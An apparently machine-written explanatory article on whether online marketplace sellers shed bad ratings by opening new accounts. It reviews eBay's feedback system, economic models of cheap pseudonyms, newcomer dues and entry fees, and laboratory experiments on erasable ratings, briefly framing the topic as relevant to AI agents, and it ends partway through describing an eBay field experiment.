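# Do Online Sellers Escape Bad Feedback by Opening New Accounts? The Evidence, and What It Suggests for AI Agents

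## How marketplace ratings work and how a new account can undo them

An online marketplace is a website where independent sellers offer goods or services to buyers who have usually never dealt with them before. eBay, which opened in 1995 as an auction site, is the best-known early example. Buyers commonly pay before seeing the item, and the seller may live on another continent. To make this risk acceptable, most marketplaces let buyers rate a seller after each sale and show the ratings to later visitors. Researchers call this a reputation system.

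A rating, however, belongs to an account, the registered name under which someone trades, and one person or firm may hold several accounts. A seller whose account has collected complaints may therefore be able to abandon it and open a new one with no record. If many sellers do this, ratings protect buyers much less than they seem to. How often sellers do this is also relevant to AI agents, software systems that trade or carry out tasks for someone with limited supervision, because a new identity for an agent can cost almost nothing.

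### What buyers on eBay could see

eBay's early rules were simple, and Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, set them out in full. To register, a person gave eBay a name and contact details and chose a pseudonym, which was all that other users saw. eBay checked very little of this; for buyers, at least, it confirmed only that the email address worked. After a sale each side could leave the other one line of text and a score of +1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative), though neither had to. At first anybody could rate anybody. From February 1999 a negative had to refer to a particular transaction, and a year later the same rule covered every rating, so that only the seller and the winning bidder could rate each other.

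eBay's search results showed titles and current prices but nothing about the sellers. An item's page showed the seller's pseudonym and a single score, the number of different users who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. Clicking on the score opened a profile with counts of positive, neutral and negative feedback from the past week, month and six months, with the comments below, newest first. eBay offered no easy way to pick out the complaints, so buyers had to scroll through the comments to find them.

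The single number did not distinguish a seller with 100 satisfied customers and no angry ones from a seller with 120 satisfied customers and 20 angry ones, since both scored 100. In March 2003, according to *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006), eBay began to display the percentage of positive ratings and the date the seller had registered as well. The date helps buyers tell a new account from an old one that seldom sells. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes a later version in which the percentage covers only the last twelve months and leaves out repeat ratings from the same buyer in the same week. Since 2008, sellers have been able to give buyers only a positive rating or none, so they can no longer answer a complaint with a negative rating.

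### Why a rating should restrain a seller

A village shopkeeper treats customers decently partly because they will return, but an eBay buyer probably won't buy from the same seller again. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), in *Reputation Systems*, explain how ratings help using political scientist Robert Axelrod's phrase "the shadow of the future", meaning that people behave better now when they expect others to remember it later. Strangers who trade once don't have that expectation, but public ratings create it by informing the seller's future buyers. A buyer who receives a scratched record can do little to the seller on her own, but later bidders can read her complaint and bid less or go elsewhere.

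Economists distinguish two problems that ratings have to address. One is adverse selection, in which poor sellers are drawn into a market because buyers cannot tell them from good ones. Resnick and colleagues illustrate it with old LPs. Some sellers own well-kept records, and others own scratched ones that they describe as well kept. Buyers cannot tell which is which, so they offer a price in between. The owners of the good records find that price too low and withdraw. As the average quality drops, buyers lower their offers again, and in the end mostly scratched records remain. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 as the "market for lemons".

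Moral hazard concerns what a given seller does once the buyer can no longer watch. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) gives a numerical example. A seller can deliver a good item, which costs him 1 and is worth 3 to the buyer, or a poor one, which costs him nothing and is worth 1. He promises the good item and the buyer pays in advance, so he can save 1 by sending the poor item instead. Bidders foresee this and offer only 1, which leaves him earning 1 per sale. If they could trust him, they would bid up to 3 and he would keep 2, so his inability to bind himself to his promise costs him money.

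Now suppose the marketplace has ratings, every buyer reports honestly, and every later bidder reads the reports. A trusted seller who cheats once earns 3 instead of 2 on that sale, but bidders then offer him only 1, so he earns 1 less on every later sale. Leaving aside any preference for money today, he should deliver the good item if he expects more than one later sale, even if no buyer would ever sue or meet him.

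All of this assumes that the seller keeps the same identity. Resnick and colleagues list long-lived identities among the properties a reputation system needs, along with visible feedback and buyers who act on it. Under eBay's early rules, users could change pseudonyms at any time and keep their feedback, but they could also leave it behind by registering again with a new email address. eBay put obstacles in the way of this. For example, anyone registering with a free Hotmail address had to give a credit card number, and eBay might notice if the same number was used twice. Resnick and Zeckhauser judged that this made returning under a new identity harder but still possible.

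### What a seller can do after bad feedback

A seller who has just received a complaint can carry on and improve. If she had 99 positives before the negative, her rating is now 99 percent, and another hundred good sales will raise it to 99.5. Under the twelve-month rule, the complaint eventually stops counting toward the percentage. If buyers are forgiving, she may only need to be patient.

A seller can also keep her account and make less effort. Cabral and Hortaçsu explain why this less obvious response might be rational. In their model, some sellers are reliable by nature, while others serve buyers well only by making an effort they would rather avoid. As long as a seller of the second kind has a spotless record, buyers can mistake her for a reliable one, which makes the effort worthwhile. One negative rating more or less reveals which kind she is. Buyers then expect mediocre service whatever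 she does, so she gains little from further effort and stops making it. The model therefore implies that bad feedback makes service worse, at least for a seller who stays.

A seller with bad feedback can also leave the marketplace. Exit here means only that an account stops trading. Her business may no longer be profitable, or she may move it to another marketplace, though she normally can't take her ratings with her. (Amazon at first let sellers import their eBay ratings, but stopped when eBay objected that the ratings were its property.) A seller may also decide to leave before the bad feedback arrives. She then has no future sales to protect, so she may take payment for a last batch of orders and ship nothing.

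The remaining option is re-entry, in which the owner of an account that stopped trading sells again on the same or a similar market through a new account or listing with no record. Dellarocas describes a full cycle in which a trader builds a good reputation, exploits it by cheating, disappears and returns with a clean record. Cabral and Hortaçsu note that, in simple theory, sellers on a site where a new identity costs almost nothing should abandon an account at the first negative rating and start again under another name. Whether that is sensible depends on how buyers treat new sellers.

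### When a new account pays

Three amounts of money settle the matter, all of them measured against what an established account with a clean record would earn. Let L be the income that the seller loses by keeping the damaged account. Let N be the newcomer penalty, the income she gives up, through lower prices or fewer sales, while a new account has little or no record. Let c be the account cost, which is whatever she must spend in money, time and documents to obtain the new account. Keeping the old account costs her L and replacing it costs her c + N, so re-entry pays when

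c + N < L.

*Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) uses the same comparison in a formal model. In the model, a seller re-registers as soon as his damaged profile is worth less to him than a beginner's profile.

The seller will choose whichever course is cheaper, so ratings can cost her at most the smaller of L and c + N. She may lose less than either if she has something better to do elsewhere. If a single fraud brings in more than this limit, ratings alone will not deter it, though a card company that reverses the payment, the police, or her own conscience might.

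Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller earns $1,000 a month from an account in good standing. She takes payment for some orders and ships nothing, and the complaints cut her earnings to $800 a month for a year, after which buyers forget. L is therefore $2,400. A new account would earn $700 a month for four months and then catch up, so N is $1,200, and getting the account costs another $100 in fees and trouble. Replacing the account costs $1,300 in all, which is $1,100 less than she would lose by keeping the old one. If the unshipped orders brought in $2,000, the fraud would leave her $400 poorer if she had to keep her old account, but $700 richer if she could replace it.

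If the marketplace in the example closed any account that attracted such complaints, L would rise to everything the account would ever have earned, a far larger sum. The ceiling would stay at $1,300, though, because the seller was going to abandon the account anyway. Once L exceeds c + N, harsher treatment of the old account does nothing more to deter fraud. If the marketplace instead charged a non-refundable $1,500 for each new account, in place of the $100, replacing the account would cost $2,700. The seller would then keep the damaged account, and the ceiling would rise to $2,400. That would make the $2,000 fraud unprofitable, but not a $3,000 one.

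Honest beginners would also have to pay that fee, just as they already bear the newcomer penalty. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the resulting convention, in which newcomers "pay their dues". The penalty has some use even where buyers rarely complain. Resnick and Zeckhauser point out that unreliable sellers may decide never to enter if they must accept poor prices at the start and expect bad ratings to follow. N can therefore work against adverse selection too.

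It is less clear what would keep N high on a site like eBay. Cabral and Hortaçsu consider several explanations and find a problem with each. New sellers could spend heavily on advertising, but advertising plays little part on eBay. They could start with low prices, but bidders largely set the prices and have no reason to bid low on an item they think is good. Their sales could start low and grow slowly, but that would require an implausible amount of monitoring and coordination among buyers. Or they might have to spend time as buyers before anyone would buy from them, but this may be fairly easy, since anecdotally positive ratings are easier to earn by buying than by selling, and people looking at a profile do not distinguish between the two.

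The penalty also varies with the seller. Someone with ten ratings is nearly a newcomer, so she loses little beyond c by starting over, and a single negative weighs heavily among so few ratings. Someone with five thousand positives would give up a great deal. Other things equal, re-entry should therefore occur mainly among young accounts. The condition assumes that the seller can estimate L and N, but real sellers are presumably guessing at both.

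### What outsiders can observe

A researcher can see from eBay's public pages that an account has stopped trading, but not what its owner did next. She may have retired, moved to a different site, or kept selling through another account, either one she already had or one she opened recently. Researchers also have to decide when an account counts as having stopped. Cabral and Hortaçsu counted eBay sellers as gone if they had made no transaction for 45 days or if eBay no longer recognised their ID, so a seller on a long holiday could be counted as gone.

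Even with a company's internal data, researchers may not be able to tell which accounts belong to the same seller. eBay gave Resnick and Zeckhauser its transactions for five months of 1999, but first removed email addresses, pseudonyms and everything else that could identify a person, to protect its users. Those details might have linked an old account to a new one.

Exit and re-entry therefore require different evidence. Every re-entry under a new account begins with an old account going quiet, so the number of exits is an upper limit on how many owners came back, but the actual number could be zero. A better estimate requires finding linked accounts, meaning accounts that share an owner, by matching traces such as photographs, wording or location.

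On some sites a seller can shed bad ratings without opening a second account. Airbnb, the home-rental marketplace, shows guests' ratings on the page for a particular home. A host with a poorly rated flat may be able to take that page down and list the same flat again without its old ratings. The host then needs only to make a new page, and checking the host's identity does not make that harder unless Airbnb also recognises the flat. Researchers who tracked only hosts would miss the change, and if they tracked only listings they would count the old and new pages as two unrelated homes.

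## What theory predicts when new names are free

The worse a market treats beginners, the less a seller gains by replacing a damaged account. Friedman and Resnick worked out how badly a market must treat beginners to give its members a reason to behave well when new names are free. Their model covers any large group of strangers who deal with one another under pseudonyms, such as eBay traders, backgammon players or members of a support forum.

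### The model

In each period, chance sorts the active players into pairs. Both members of a pair decide at the same moment whether to cooperate, which on a marketplace would mean sending the item as described or paying for it, or to defect. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

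Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, but each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

At the end of each period, a share α of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrive. If α is 0.1, the average player stays for ten periods. Players don't know in advance when they will leave, so the model has no sellers who plan to quit and cheat on their last orders.

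A public record shows everything that each name has done, but not who is using it. At the start of any period, a player can drop her name and take a new one for free, and the other players then cannot tell her from a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick look for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only her own. They compare equilibria by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

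### Punishing the offender or punishing everyone

When names are fixed, players can follow a simple rule of cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who kept to the rule last period, and defecting against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 this period. If she is still in the game next period, which has probability 1 − α, her partner defects. This lowers her payoff by 2, because she gets −1 instead of 1 (or 0 instead of 2, if she defects again). She therefore gains nothing overall by cheating as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which means that no more than half of the players leave each period.

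When names are free, the same rule fails. A player can cheat, take a new name and meet a partner who cooperates with her because she looks like a newcomer. She can do this every period and earn 2 each time. Everyone else can do the same, so cooperation breaks down.

If all players defect forever after anyone's first defection, a cheat can't escape punishment by taking a new name, because the punishment doesn't depend on knowing who she is. She gains 1 by cheating and then loses 1 in every period she has left, which is nine periods on average when α is 0.1. This threat keeps everyone cooperating if nobody makes mistakes.

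But people make mistakes. They hit the wrong key or lose their connection mid-game, and a few may enjoy causing trouble. In a group of 10,000 players who each slip once in a thousand choices, about ten defections will occur in the first period, and cooperation then ends for good. A shorter punishment doesn't help in a group this size, because new mistakes would restart it in almost every period. With fixed names, mistakes do little harm because only the players who make them suffer. Friedman and Resnick show that if players slip with a small probability ε, the average payoff is still at least 1 − 2ε, or 0.998 here.

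### How large the dues must be

The alternative is to make it unpleasant to be new. A player is a veteran if her current name has a record, and a newcomer otherwise. Two veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, but in some periods the veteran defects to collect "dues". A public random signal determines whether veterans collect dues in a given period, and q is the probability that they do. If a player breaks these rules, everyone she meets under that name afterwards defects, so she does best to drop it and start again with a new one.

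The smallest q that deters cheating is easy to find for a large population without mistakes, in which a share α of the players are new in any period. A player who cheats gains 1 now. If she survives, she returns next period as a newcomer, and what this costs her depends on whether dues are payable and whom she meets:

- If dues are payable and she meets a veteran, which has probability 1 − α, she gets −1. As a veteran she would have got 1, so she loses 2.
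- If dues are payable and she meets another newcomer, which has probability α, she gets 1. As a veteran she would have collected dues and got 2, so she loses 1.
- If dues are not payable, she loses nothing.

Her expected loss next period is therefore q × [2(1 − α) + α], or q(2 − α). After that she is a veteran again and loses nothing more. Since she survives with probability 1 − α, cheating does not pay if

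(1 − α) × q(2 − α) ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

The same calculation applies to a newcomer who would rather avoid the dues. If she defects against the veteran, she gets 0 instead of −1, also a gain of 1, but then she has to start over and face the dues again.

When α is 0.1, q must be at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), so veterans demand dues about 58 percent of the time. In the condition c + N < L, the account cost c is zero and the newcomer penalty N is q(2 − α), or about 1.11. The penalty must slightly exceed the 1 that a player gains by cheating, because one cheater in ten leaves before incurring it.

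The cost to the group follows from the payoff table. Each defection lowers a pair's total by 1, so the average payoff is 1 minus the share of players who defect. The only players who defect are veterans who meet newcomers when dues are payable, and their share is (1 − α) × α × q. With the smallest sufficient q this comes to α/(2 − α), which leaves an average payoff of

1 − α/(2 − α),

or about 0.947 when α is 0.1, compared with 1 under fixed names. Newcomers earn slightly less than nothing in their first period, while veterans earn a little over 1 in each later one. Over an average life of ten periods a player collects about 9.5 instead of 10. The loss per person is always around half a unit, so the loss per period depends mostly on turnover. If 1 percent of players leave each period the average payoff is 0.995, and if 25 percent leave it is 0.857.

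Friedman and Resnick point to several customs that resemble dues. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation had to send first and hope the other would reciprocate. Some experimental evidence also suggests that disposable reputations are harmful. In *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems*, Wibral found less trust and less trustworthiness where sellers could erase their ratings.

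The model determines the size of the newcomer penalty, which has to be about as large as the gain from cheating, but not how often people will change names. In the equilibrium above, nobody cheats on purpose, but every player who defects by accident and remains in the game comes back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick show that payoffs would be the same for everyone if she kept her old name and the others treated her as a newcomer. Frequent re-entry is therefore compatible with very little deliberate cheating.

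### Why other conventions do little better

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better than one that penalizes all newcomers, although it seems wasteful to penalize genuine newcomers for offences that other people might commit. Their proof applies when α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare, and the population is large enough for some mistakes to happen in nearly every period.

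In a large population, the only way to deter cheating is to make newcomers do worse than veterans on average, whatever happened the period before. Veterans could waive the dues after any period without a defection, but such periods hardly ever occur. They could also demand more from newcomers after a period with many defections and less after a period with few, but one deliberate defection would barely change what the next period's newcomers can expect. If mistakes produce about a hundred defections per period, give or take ten, a player who is thinking of cheating can ignore the effect of adding one more.

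Some ways of creating this gap reduce the group's total payoff less than others. When a veteran defects against a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the group loses 1. When two newcomers defect against each other, each loses 1, so the group loses 2. Schemes in which newcomers play for low stakes among themselves are therefore less efficient than dues. In any equilibrium with close to the best possible average payoff, almost all defections must be by veterans against newcomers.

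### Entry fees

A marketplace can also charge a fee for each new name. Newcomers can then receive full cooperation from the start, because a player who cheats and returns under a new name has to pay again. When α is 0.1 and everyone values money equally, a fee worth 1.11 is enough. If the operator shares the receipts among the current players, each of them can expect to get back what she paid, and the group loses nothing. A long registration form would also deter name changes, but the time spent filling it in would be wasted.

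Sharing out the receipts may lead people to stay on only to collect their share, and those who expect to leave soon will never recover the fee. If the operator keeps the money instead, the fee will drive some people away. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with poor players, to whom a dollar matters a hundred times as much as it does to wealthy ones. With α at 0.1, a lifetime of full cooperation is worth 10, so a poor player will pay at most 10 to join. To a wealthy player, a fee of 10 is a loss of only 0.1, while cheating earns her 1. Deterring her would take a fee of at least 111, so any fee that poor players would pay leaves wealthy ones free to cheat.

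Dues have the same weakness when some players have more to gain from the game than others. Players could instead post a deposit that they forfeit if they misbehave, but this requires an authority that can determine who misbehaved and that the players trust.

### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier". A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one such name for a given field of activity and certifies that it has done so. People can still use ordinary names, but other players will defect against them, so everyone has a reason to choose a certified one. Players can then go back to punishing only the offender. Newcomers pay no dues, poor players can join, and the average payoff returns to almost 1.

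The intermediary can certify a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain how with an analogy. A player writes her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the player can then show to others as a certificate. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same electronically.

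This protects privacy less than perfectly. An intermediary that sees a new pseudonym appear just after issuing a certificate can guess whose it is, unless the player waits a while before using it. The scheme also presupposes a reliable way of proving one's real identity to the intermediary, and a determined cheat could still borrow the identities of friends. (A marketplace that checks passports can limit people to one account too, but then it knows who they are.)

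Someone must also decide how much activity one name should cover. If a single name covers every auction site, a seller's bad reputation follows her to all of them. The shared name also links activities she may want to keep separate, such as selling both children's toys and sex toys, an example Friedman and Resnick give.

### Imperfect, missing and edited records

About half of the eBay transactions that Resnick and Zeckhauser examined received no rating from the buyer, and ratings can be wrong. Dellarocas allows for both problems in his model of binary feedback, in which honest sellers sometimes get negative ratings and cheats sometimes avoid them. He finds that if sellers can change names for free, the marketplace must start each new seller with the worst possible profile to prevent sellers from gaining by re-registering.

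Dellarocas's formulas also show that the less reliable the ratings are, the larger the penalty on beginners must be. If the site displays only a seller's latest rating and every beginner starts with one negative, the penalty, ignoring the small effect of discounting, equals what a seller saves by cheating once, divided by the amount by which cheating raises the chance of a negative. If honest sellers get negatives 1 percent of the time and cheats 99 percent of the time, the penalty is 1.02 times the saving. If half of the dissatisfied buyers say nothing and the site counts silence as approval, the penalty doubles. A longer displayed history also increases it, since a seller who must start with thirty negatives gives up thirty times as much as one who starts with one. Dellarocas proves that no system that publishes sellers' past ratings, in full or in part, can do better than one that shows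 only the latest. He suggested that eBay start new members with some negatives.

Cooperation is possible even without a public record. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study games in which either partner can leave for a stranger at any time. Partners must go through a "hazing" period of lower payoffs before they cooperate fully. In one example, each partner earns 4 in the first round, 5 in the second and 8 in every round after that. A player who cheats after the second round earns 14 once, a gain of 6, but then has to start again with someone new and loses 4 + 3 = 7 over the next two rounds. If partners skipped the second round, she would lose only 4 by starting again, and by cheating one partner after another she would average 9 per round, more than the 8 that loyal partners earn. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond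 Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, extend this to partners in different roles, such as buyers and sellers, and show that the hazing period that sacrifices the least may have to take more from one partner than the other.

Sellers can do more damage by removing individual complaints than by taking a new name, because a new name also erases their praise. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) gives the example of restaurants that bribe customers to delete bad reviews on Yelp. Friedman and Resnick's players, by contrast, can only keep or discard a whole record. Suppose that diners see the surviving reviews but not how many people have eaten at the restaurant. A bad meal then never leaves the restaurant worse off than before, so it will make an effort only if one more good review would improve its prospects substantially. Its prospects cannot keep improving forever,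 and it will stop making an effort once they level off. Pei proves that players who stay in such a market long enough will almost never cooperate.

### Honest and dishonest sellers

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players differ only in their histories. Real sellers also differ in character or ability, and Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) document that eBay sellers differ consistently in how they behave. Buyers therefore have a second reason to distrust a seller with a short record, who may be dishonest or less able.

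*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) shows that such distrust can leave a firm with almost no gain from building a reputation. In the paper's model, some firms always supply good quality and never erase anything. Others are opportunists who can erase a bad outcome for less than it would cost them to supply good quality. Consumers never see the bad outcomes, so they can recognize an honest firm only by its long run of good ones. The longer honest firms stay in business, the longer the run that consumers expect, and the longer it takes a new firm to win their trust. If firms last long enough, an opportunist earns little more over its life than it would if nobody ever trusted it, even when opportunists are rare, because the gain from a reputation comes so late.

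### Credit, and several names at once

Economists have developed the theory of free names furthest for lending, partly because people on blockchains borrow through accounts that do not reveal their owners. *Anonymous Credit* (Li and Wang, 2023) models a market in which the public can see whether an account has repaid its debts. An account that defaults can never borrow again, but its owner can open another for free. If every account could borrow the same amount, borrowers would default each time and start again. Credit limits must therefore rise as an account repays its loans, and the small first loans act as dues. Borrowers end up worse off than they could be if lenders knew who they were.

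Schneider and Taudien (2024), in *Credit and Anonymity*, ask whether lenders would keep those first loans small. Suppose that accounts either have a good record or have none. Any borrower who repays will have a good record next period, and any who defaults will have none, so the largest loan a borrower will repay doesn't depend on their current record. If lenders always lend that maximum, new and established accounts can borrow equally, a good record brings no advantage, and nobody repays. Lenders therefore have to refuse new borrowers some loans that those borrowers would have repaid. They need a reason to refuse, such as a convention of treating any borrower who asks for too much as a defaulter.

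Friedman and Resnick's game needs no such convention, because a veteran who collects dues earns 2 instead of 1. Marketplace buyers are more like the lenders. As Cabral and Hortaçsu noted, they gain nothing by bidding low for a beginner's item that they expect to be good. An account fee avoids this problem, and Schneider and Taudien find that the best fee supports larger loans than the best system with free accounts. However, the borrowers in their model are all alike, so the fee excludes none of them.

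All of these models except one of Li and Wang's also limit each person to one partner at a time. A second name is then of little use, since any time spent on it delays the progress of the first. But an online seller can take orders through ten accounts on the same afternoon. Schneider and Taudien acknowledge that if borrowers could approach unlimited lenders at once, they would open endless accounts and credit would disappear. Schneider and Taudien conjecture, however, that any cost of contacting further lenders would prevent this.

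In an extended version of Li and Wang's model, a borrower can pay to meet additional lenders whom she will be unable to repay, and the lenders cannot tell these meetings from ordinary ones. Lenders protect themselves by keeping loans to new accounts too small for the fraud to cover its cost. The less it costs to approach another lender, the smaller those loans must be. One remedy is to require anyone who opens an account to prove they have spent resources, for example on a computation that takes substantial time and computing power. Honest borrowers must meet this requirement too, but Li and Wang show that it can still leave them better off if the cost of approaching lenders is low enough, because it lets them borrow more.

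## Experiments with erasable ratings and with new accounts

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players treat newcomers just badly enough that no one gains by cheating and then starting again under a new identity. Marketplace records seldom show whether real buyers treat newcomers this way, but experimenters in a laboratory can see every change of identity and can run the same market with and without the option to change.

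### Three markets in Bonn

Wibral recruited 288 students at the University of Bonn and divided them into 24 groups of six buyers and six sellers, who kept their roles for all 20 rounds. In each round, a buyer met a randomly chosen seller, never the same one twice in a row, and both received 10 points. The buyer could send the seller any part of the 10 points. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the seller decided how much to give back. If the buyer sent everything and the seller returned 15 of the resulting 30, both ended up better off, but the seller could keep all 30. The amount sent measures the buyer's trust, and the buyer's percentage gain or loss on that amount measures the seller's honesty.

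After each exchange, the buyer had to rate the seller as good, neutral or bad. The next buyer saw the seller's latest rating and how many of each kind she had received before deciding how much to send. In eight groups, these ratings were permanent. In another eight, the seller could erase them at the start of any round, at no cost, and the buyer then learned only that he faced a new player. The remaining groups had no ratings. Wibral started each group with three buyers and three sellers and added one of each in rounds 4, 8 and 13 to make the "new player" label believable.

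| Average per round | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points sent by the buyer, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyer's gain on what he sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyer's earnings | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Seller's earnings | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

Erasable ratings made buyers more cautious and sellers less honest. Buyers sent nothing in 15 percent of rounds, compared with 8 percent under permanent ratings. Sellers who had received something kept all of it 15 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent under permanent ratings. Sellers as a group earned the same either way, so buyers bore the whole loss. Buyers still gained 36 percent on what they sent, more than twice their gain in the market without ratings.

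The evidence that resets do harm is stronger than the evidence that erasable ratings still do some good. Wibral's comparisons of group averages under permanent and erasable ratings gave p-values of 0.09 for trust and 0.06 for honesty, and regressions on individual decisions gave somewhat clearer results. The difference in honesty between erasable ratings and no ratings is of borderline significance, and the difference in trust could easily be chance. Groups also varied widely. Buyers in one group with erasable ratings lost 6 percent on what they sent, while buyers in another gained 81 percent.

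### Who reset, and when

Sellers erased their ratings in 28 percent of the rounds in which they could. In 63 percent of these erasures, the seller had exactly one more bad rating than good ones, and in another 25 percent she had equal numbers of each. Of the sellers with exactly one more bad rating than good ones, 86 percent erased their ratings.

This was sensible, given how buyers behaved. They sent an average of 3.29 points to a seller with one more bad rating than good, 4.88 to a new player, 4.89 to a seller with equal numbers of each, and 6.79 to a seller with one more good rating than bad. Resetting was free, so a seller could expect to receive more by doing it as soon as her bad ratings outnumbered her good ones.

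Some sellers appear to have planned further ahead. Those who kept a record for several rounds typically gave buyers a profit at first, then, in the last round before erasing it, returned less than they had received, which is the cycle Dellarocas described. Many other sellers never followed this cycle and fell roughly into two groups, one that reset at most once and returned a good deal, and another that reset often and returned little. In the final round, when ratings could no longer matter, 11 of the 34 sellers who received points still gave the buyer a gain of at least 50 percent.

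After the first round, nine out of ten players who appeared new were sellers who had reset their ratings. Buyers lost 10 percent on what they sent to these sellers but gained 40 percent on what they sent to genuine newcomers. Since buyers could not tell the two apart, they sent new players a third less than in the market with permanent ratings (4.88 points instead of 7.38). Honest beginners therefore received less because other sellers had reset, much as the theory predicts.

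However, the dues were too small to make resetting unprofitable. A seller who reset every round and returned nothing would have kept about 14.6 points each time, because the 4.88 points that buyers sent to new players were tripled. A seller whose record was good enough for buyers to send her all 10 points would have kept 14.8 if she gave them a gain of 52 percent, the average among sellers with a record, and she would have needed several rounds to build that record. When ratings could be erased, sellers who received more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 points a round, against 18.39 for those with more good than bad. Under permanent ratings there was no significant difference.

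Buyers would have earned more by sending new players nothing. But a buyer who sent nothing could not leave a rating, so if every buyer had done this, no new player could have received one.

Wibral repeated the comparison with 96 more students and a simpler game, in which the buyer chooses whether to buy and the seller chooses whether to ship. Sellers shipped 88 percent of orders when their histories were permanent and 69 percent when they could erase them. Buyers bought from new sellers 96 percent of the time when histories were permanent and 52 percent when they were erasable.

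Because the groups differed only in whether sellers could reset, the experiment establishes that the option itself made sellers less honest. But the 28 percent figure for resets can't serve as an estimate of re-entry on a real marketplace, because sellers in Bonn had bad records to erase far more often than eBay sellers do. Buyers had to leave a rating and sellers could not retaliate, so 37 percent of ratings were bad, compared with about 1 percent on eBay. Resetting was also free and available in every round, and the stakes were small. At 3.5 cents a point, even a seller who kept the largest possible transfer made only about a euro.

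### When buyers can choose and sellers set prices

In Yamagishi and Matsuda's (2003) experiment, *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, buyers could look for a different seller and sellers could attract buyers with a lower price, neither of which was possible in Wibral's. The participants, students in Japan, each acted as both buyer and seller. About every 50 seconds, a student received 100 yen (roughly a dollar), spent between 10 and 100 yen of it on producing a good, and kept the rest. The amount spent was the good's true quality. The seller then advertised the good at any quality and set a price. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, when the experimenters gave them one and a half times what the seller had spent on producing the good.

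When sellers were anonymous, average quality over 45 minutes was about 30, and by the last five minutes it had fallen to 12, close to the minimum. When buyers could see either a permanent name or a permanent rating, average quality was about 71. In another experiment, with 34 students, buyers saw both the name and the rating, but sellers could take a new name at any time and return to a rating of zero. Average quality was 44, so here too the ratings lost much, but not all, of their value.

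These students changed names seven times on average, but 38 percent never did. Those whose rating averaged zero or less changed names 12 times, compared with two or three times for those with a positive average. The more a seller exaggerated quality, the more often she changed her name (the correlation was 0.88). Sellers also tended to earn more if they changed names often.

Yamagishi and Matsuda then ran some markets where buyers could give only zero or positive scores and others where they could give only zero or negative ones. A new name starts at zero, which is the best possible score in the negative-only markets and the worst in the positive-only ones. Dellarocas's model implies that marketplaces should start new sellers at the worst score. Students changed names 10 times on average in the negative-only markets and fewer than two times in the positive-only ones. Quality was higher with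 negative scores in the first five minutes, before sellers began changing names to erase them, but by the end it was significantly higher with positive scores.

These experiments were small. Only 12 students, in two groups, traded with negative scores, and the difference in quality over the whole 45 minutes was not statistically significant. The comparison between permanent and changeable names is also between two separate experiments, and students were not randomly assigned to them. The statistical tests treat traders in the same market as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, the basic pattern matches Wibral's, even though the market was designed quite differently.

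### Charging a little for hiding

In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei tested whether a small cost would discourage people from concealing who they are. At the University of Michigan, 236 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with partners changing at random. Each player had an identification number. In some groups, players could hide their number for a round, and nobody could later look up what they had done in that round. Two cooperating players earned 25 points each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 30.

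When hiding was free, players hid in 30 to 40 percent of rounds, and cooperation was 19 to 32 percentage points lower than in matching groups where nobody could hide. When hiding cost 2 points, players hid in about 3 percent of rounds, and cooperation was about as high as when nobody could hide. The effect is surprisingly large, since the charge was less than half of the 5 points a player could gain by defecting. Kamei suggests that people may find a free option especially tempting.

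A marketplace probably could not rely on such a small fee to work as well. Kamei's players knew that a partner without a number had chosen to hide it, and they cooperated with such partners much less often. But in a marketplace, a seller with a new account can pass for an honest beginner.

Hiding also differs from having a pseudonym. In *Doing Good in the Digital World*, Guo (2023) had groups of four contribute to a common fund over 32 rounds. When members could see who had contributed what, they gave as much under random three-digit numbers as under their own photographs. Participants could not take a new number, so the experiment did not test resets directly, but it supports Friedman and Resnick's view that a permanent pseudonym can restrain people without revealing who they are.

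### The price of a clean account on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in a real marketplace. One of its co-authors, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay from an account with positive feedback from more than 2,000 buyers and a single negative. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots, with starting prices between $5 and $50. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, went to the old account and the other to a new one. The two lots went on sale two weeks apart with the same starting price and information, but on pages that looked different, so that buyers would not notice the connection. Swanson gave all buyers the same service.

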